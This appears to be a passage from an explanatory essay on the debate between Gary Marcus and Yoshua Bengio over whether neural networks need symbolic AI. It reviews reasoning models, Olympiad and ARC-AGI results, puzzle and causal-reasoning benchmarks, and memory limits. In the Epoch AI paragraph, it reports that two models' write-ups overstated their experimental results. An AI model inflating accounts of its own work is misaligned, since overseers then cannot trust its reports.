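By 2025 the dispute had moved to reasoning models, which are large language models trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Many can also call a code interpreter. Asked to multiply 4,827 by 3,916, such a model can write a line of Python, run it, and read back the result, 18,902,532. The interpreter's multiplication is an operation over variables in Marcus's sense, because it works for any two whole numbers, including pairs nobody has multiplied before.

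In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (July 2025), Marcus argued that two such models, from OpenAI and xAI, had proved him right. Belle and Marcus also count the use of code interpreters as neurosymbolic in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026). They complain that developers do not always acknowledge this use, so people credit the language model alone with powerful reasoning. They grant in a footnote that it is debatable whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a dedicated logic solver.

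One objection is that this sets the bar too low. An anonymous commenter in the forum thread *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI* wrote that if an interpreter is enough, the major AI companies have been "winning" since 2022. A more substantial objection is that the network learns when to call the interpreter and what code to write, so people no longer have to write the rules for each problem. Having to write them was a large part of Bengio's complaint about symbolic AI.

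Marcus had answered a version of this in 2022. He distinguished how a system acquires an ability from how it works afterwards, and wrote that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". By that definition, a model is a hybrid while it is calling Python. But such a model shows only that symbolic tools are useful. Marcus's larger claim was that robust reasoning requires symbol manipulation, and testing that claim requires seeing what models can do without the tools.

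The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, is such a test. It has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants must write full proofs. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two systems that Belle and Marcus cite as neurosymbolic successes. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a symbolic deduction engine, and AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal language. The systems solved four problems and scored 28 points, a silver-medal score, but needed up to three days for some of them.

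A year later, language models did better without that machinery:

| | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Gemini Deep Think | Experimental reasoning model |
| Form of the problems | Formal translation | Official text | Official text |
| Time | Up to three days for a problem | 4.5-hour sessions | 4.5-hour sessions |
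| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Score | 28 of 42 | 35 of 42 | 35 of 42 |

Both 2025 scores were just enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Gemini's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's proofs. OpenAI said its model had no tools or internet access. Google DeepMind said Gemini worked in natural language from start to finish, though the company had given it good solutions to other problems and some general advice on Olympiad questions.

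These results are strong evidence against the view that reasoning at this level needs an external symbolic engine. They fit Bengio's bet better than Marcus's, although the companies published too little about the training to rule out that it used symbolic checkers. The results do not show whether the networks developed something like variables and bindings internally, which is the test Marcus proposed in 2020.

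Marcus could also point out that a written proof consists of symbols. But if writing out steps makes a network neurosymbolic, the term covers almost every reasoning model. Some advocates of neurosymbolic AI use the term more narrowly. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) presents the field as an alternative to ever more computing power, step-by-step prompting and alignment by reinforcement learning.

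Researchers still disagree about whether neural networks need symbolic AI. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a large majority of respondents said that neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence, and most thought that a large amount of symbolic AI would be necessary, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025). Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told the same reporter that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element was "probably a mistake". Marcus has since cited Apple's study of reasoning models on puzzles as further support for hybrid systems, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*.

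## How do today's reasoning models do on the goals Bengio named?

Reasoning models have made the most progress on the deliberate, step-by-step thinking that Bengio called System 2. They also handle new combinations and unfamiliar settings much better than the networks of 2019, though it is often hard to tell how new a test is to them. Tests from 2025 found clear weaknesses in causal inference and long-term memory.

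### How a reasoning model works

To build a reasoning model, developers first pretrain a transformer to imitate human writing. Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) that the training material is a large fraction of everything ever digitized. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the model to write a "chain of thought", a series of intermediate steps, before it answers.

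The written steps matter because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before producing the next word. Each word it writes becomes part of its next input, so it can write down a partial result and continue from there.

Reinforcement learning works best on problems whose answers a program can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model attempts each problem several times, and in the simplest version an attempt earns a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then compares the attempts with one another:

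A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 2 of 8 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets A = −0.58. Training then makes the words in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, without anyone having to mark the individual steps.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in this way without human examples of reasoning. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its chains of thought grew longer. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) gives a similar account of o1, the first widely known reasoning model, which learned to break problems into smaller steps and correct its errors. Developers can also improve a trained model's answers by letting it write a longer chain of thought or make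 several attempts.

### Reasoning

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He worked with the company's model Claude and guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long in the formal language Lean, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

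In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input.

Famous proofs show what the best models can do at their best, but not how often they succeed. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) measures the success rate on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Graders had first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors. However, the problems were well defined, so the test doesn't measure the ability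 to choose a good problem, which is also part of research.

The Apple study that Marcus cited, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), gave a much worse impression. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles of increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The reasoning models did better than ordinary language models on puzzles of medium difficulty, but neither kind solved any of the hardest ones. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the solution method did not help.

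Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test caused some of the failures. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15, so the longest solutions exceed a model's output limit. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, the models wrote it correctly. Apple also used a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river by boat without breaking certain rules, and it included versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution.

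The point about the river puzzle is decisive, but output limits explain only part of the models' trouble with the Tower of Hanoi. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The models solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs, as long as a solution existed. They still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around 8 disks, or 255 moves, even when they could give the solution in stages. Lawsen's program is also weak evidence of reasoning, since it appears in many programming textbooks.

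A small error rate could produce such a collapse. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time will complete 1,023 moves without an error in only 36% of attempts. At 99% per move, it will almost never succeed. In Apple's test, one wrong move failed the whole attempt, whereas Lean flags wrong steps so that a model can fix them. The puzzle results therefore show that the models of mid-2025 were unreliable at long calculations without a checker, but they do not establish a limit on what reasoning models can solve.

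### Systematic generalization

The SCAN commands that recurrent networks failed on in 2017 are no longer a serious obstacle. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's code-davinci-002 just 14 examples of how to break a long command into shorter ones and translate those in order. The model got at least 99% right on every split, including the one with longer commands. With an ordinary chain of thought it got only 16%, so it had probably not memorized the answers. But the researchers supplied the method for breaking up the commands, much as Bahdanau and colleagues had wired the right tree by hand.

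In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni themselves found a way to train a standard transformer to generalize systematically. They gave it a long series of small artificial languages, each with different meanings for its words, so that it had to work out new combinations every time. They also tested people, which they had not done for SCAN. On a task with invented words, people got 80.7% right and the network got 82.4%. The network still failed completely on SCAN's split by length. Bengio had expected systematic generalization to need new priors in the network's design, but here much of the improvement came from the training data.

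The harder tests now use mathematics. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models from Alibaba's Qwen series on separate skills, then tested them on problems that require two of those skills together. The models improved markedly on harder problems of a familiar kind, only a little on the combined problems, and almost not at all on problems that called for an unconventional strategy. These models were much smaller than the ones used for the 2026 proofs.

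### How new are the test cases?

In SCAN, Lake and Baroni knew that "jump twice" had zero probability in training because they had written the training set. Nobody can be this sure that a test question is new to a model trained on much of the internet. Companies rarely publish their training data, a test and its solutions may be online, and a reworded copy is hard to find by searching. Even if a question is new, the model may have been trained on thousands like it during reinforcement learning.

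Researchers can regain control over the training data by training a model from scratch. Zhao, Tan and colleagues did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), using short strings of letters and two operations. One replaced each letter with the letter 13 places along in the alphabet, and the other shifted the letters along the string, wrapping around at the ends. The model applied a pair of operations perfectly when the training data covered that pair, but its accuracy fell to 0.01% when it had seen the operations only in other pairings. A little extra training on the new pair fixed this, as extra "jump" examples had with SCAN.

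The model in the main experiments had 4 layers, each 32 units wide, while the largest GPT-2 had 48 layers, each 1,600 units wide. The experiments show that written steps alone do not guarantee generalization, but they are weak evidence about how a very large model behaves after training on far more varied material.

An alternative is to keep the test secret. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles by François Chollet that are meant to require little knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a transformation and must apply the same rule to a new grid. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on the private test in December 2026, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Entries had to run offline. Faisal credits the year's gains to symbolic reasoning and to adaptation during the test.

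ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, puts an agent into a game without telling it the rules or the goal. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives that model's scores on games that are not fully public. ARC Prize tested it both with a standard set-up, in which the model kept only the notes it chose to write, and with an adapter that preserved its earlier reasoning from one request to the next:

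| Reasoning effort | Own notes only | Earlier reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The same model went from a moderate score to a nearly perfect one when it could keep its train of thought. GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. These results are the best evidence so far on Bengio's goal of adapting quickly to new conditions. But the general format of the games is public, so a developer can train on similar games. Games on a screen also vary far less than the world.

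Inventing something useful is a more open-ended kind of novelty. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it had asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of the ability to invent.

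The new proofs are evidence that models can do more than recall their training data, because no model can have memorized the proof of an open problem. Together, the results suggest that models can go well beyond their training examples when a computer can check their progress quickly and exactly. They do worse when each idea needs a slow, expensive experiment.

### Causal understanding

A model can answer many questions about causes by recalling what people have written. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıçıman and colleagues (2023) gave models the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which causes the other. Their best method, using GPT-4, got 97% right. The model saw no measurements and had probably read about many of the pairs, so this is largely a test of knowledge. Bengio wanted models that could also discover the causes in an unfamiliar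 system.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha et al., 2025) came closer to this by using computer programs with hidden values. Suppose a program computes y = x + u, where u is hidden. To predict the effect of an intervention, the solver is told u, sets x to 4 and works out y. In a counterfactual question, the solver is told instead that x was 2 and y was 7, and must work out what y would have been if x had been 4. This is harder because the solver must first infer that u was 5, then keep it fixed while changing x, which gives 9.

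In 2025, the accuracy of leading models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 fell by 25% to 40% when the questions changed from interventions to counterfactuals. Vashishtha and colleagues then trained smaller Qwen models. Training them to copy a stronger model's reasoning helped on familiar kinds of program but reduced accuracy on counterfactual problems written in ordinary language. Reinforcement learning, which developers already use to train reasoning models, improved accuracy on both kinds of problem.

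ARC-AGI-3 provides further evidence from 2026. An agent can learn the rules of its games only by acting and watching what changes. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote the rules as compact logical statements and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the game and plan. This is a world model learned through intervention, which Bengio had hoped for. The written rules and shorthand also resemble the variables and operations that Marcus looks for, although his test is about what happens inside the network, not what it writes. The games are much simpler than medicine or economics, where many causes act at once and some cannot be observed.

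### Learning from little data, and remembering it

Language models still need far more data than children do. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. That is roughly 150,000 times what a child hears by the age of 13, which is fewer than 100 million words according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt et al., 2023). At a Davos panel in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said that current AI works where data is rich and fails where it is not (transcribed in Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence*, 2026). She wants systems that learn from much less data by thinking harder about it.

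After this training, however, a model can learn some new tasks from very little data. For example, GPT-6 Astra used actions efficiently in ARC-AGI-3. Goyal and Bengio had compared a prior to training data in disguise, and training data can also act as a prior, because pretraining gives the model assumptions that Bengio expected researchers to build in.

What a model learns during a task usually disappears afterwards, because its weights do not change. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, measured this alongside other abilities. Bengio and Marcus are both among its 33 authors, so by October 2025 the two men could at least agree on a list of what human-level AI requires. The list adapts a standard psychological theory of human abilities and gives ten broad areas 10 points each. These are the scores for reasoning and memory:

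| Ability | Maximum | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Induction | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Understanding other minds | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Planning | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adapting to unstated rules | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Reasoning, total** | **10** | **0** | **7** |
| Working memory | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 10 | 4 | 4 |
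| **All ten areas** | **100** | **27** | **57** |

To earn points for storage, a model would have to recall the name of someone it met yesterday, or apply a format its user explained earlier in the week. Models score low on retrieval because they tend to make up facts. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objected to the equal weights because he doubted that a system unable to retain anything new could count as generally intelligent, however well it scored elsewhere. He added that models use long inputs and external search to imitate a lasting memory.

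Parts of the table are already out of date. GPT-5 got no points for working out unstated rules from feedback, but eleven months later GPT-6 Astra did something close to this in ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored much lower when it had only its own notes, which suggests that the memory problem has lasted longer.

### How much of Bengio's programme do these models use?

Reasoning models depend on attention, the part of the programme that already worked in 2019. A chain of thought also somewhat resembles the consciousness prior. The network has a large internal state but passes on one word at a time, and those words are the kind of high-level concepts Bengio wanted networks to handle. The resemblance is loose because later steps can also use the network's internal representations of earlier words.

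Many large models also activate only some of their parts. In most layers, DeepSeek's model chooses 8 of 256 small "expert" networks for each token, a little like the competition among modules in RIMs. But nothing in the training ties an expert to a separate mechanism in the world. Developers mostly don't use the other proposals, such as sparse factor graphs and the use of adaptation speed to find causes. Bengio later proposed GFlowNets, which build a graph of concepts one node or connection at a time. He said in *Yoshua Bengio wants neural nets that reason* that he did not think this was the only possible route.

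Bengio was quick to recognize the importance of OpenAI's o1. In a Financial Times article, *AI can learn to think before it speaks*, Bengio (2024) cited o1's 83% on the AIME, against about 13% for the earlier GPT-4o, and thought AI might be about to reach human-level reasoning. He called the extra time spent on answers a new form of scaling, but thought long-term planning was still missing.

In his 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said reasoning models had broken barriers that "I and others thought were still many years into the future", but he still saw the largest gap in planning over long periods. In *Reflections by Yoshua Bengio*, a video the Canada School of Public Service published in October 2025, he put the models' reasoning and planning far below those of an average person. GPT-5's full mark for planning that same month is consistent with his view,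 because the test item covered much smaller tasks, such as planning an itinerary for three cities.

By 2026 Bengio was focusing on honesty and safety, and he no longer asked for a new type of network. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours in April that his proposed "Scientist AI" could use transformers or whatever else worked best. It would differ in its training objective and in how developers present the data. He wanted it to give probabilities for statements and to explain them through other statements, including causal ones. He expected the compositional structure of language to let it understand sentences it had never seen.

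Bengio's remaining complaint about reasoning models is that their written steps need not form a valid argument. He told 80,000 Hours that a chain of thought can be persuasive and pass the tests used in training even if it can't be broken into parts and checked the way a mathematical proof can. He thought that training a model to reason in this structured way might make it more capable as well as more honest. In September 2026, he described how models learn to talk to themselves before they answer, and said carefully that this "looks like reasoning."
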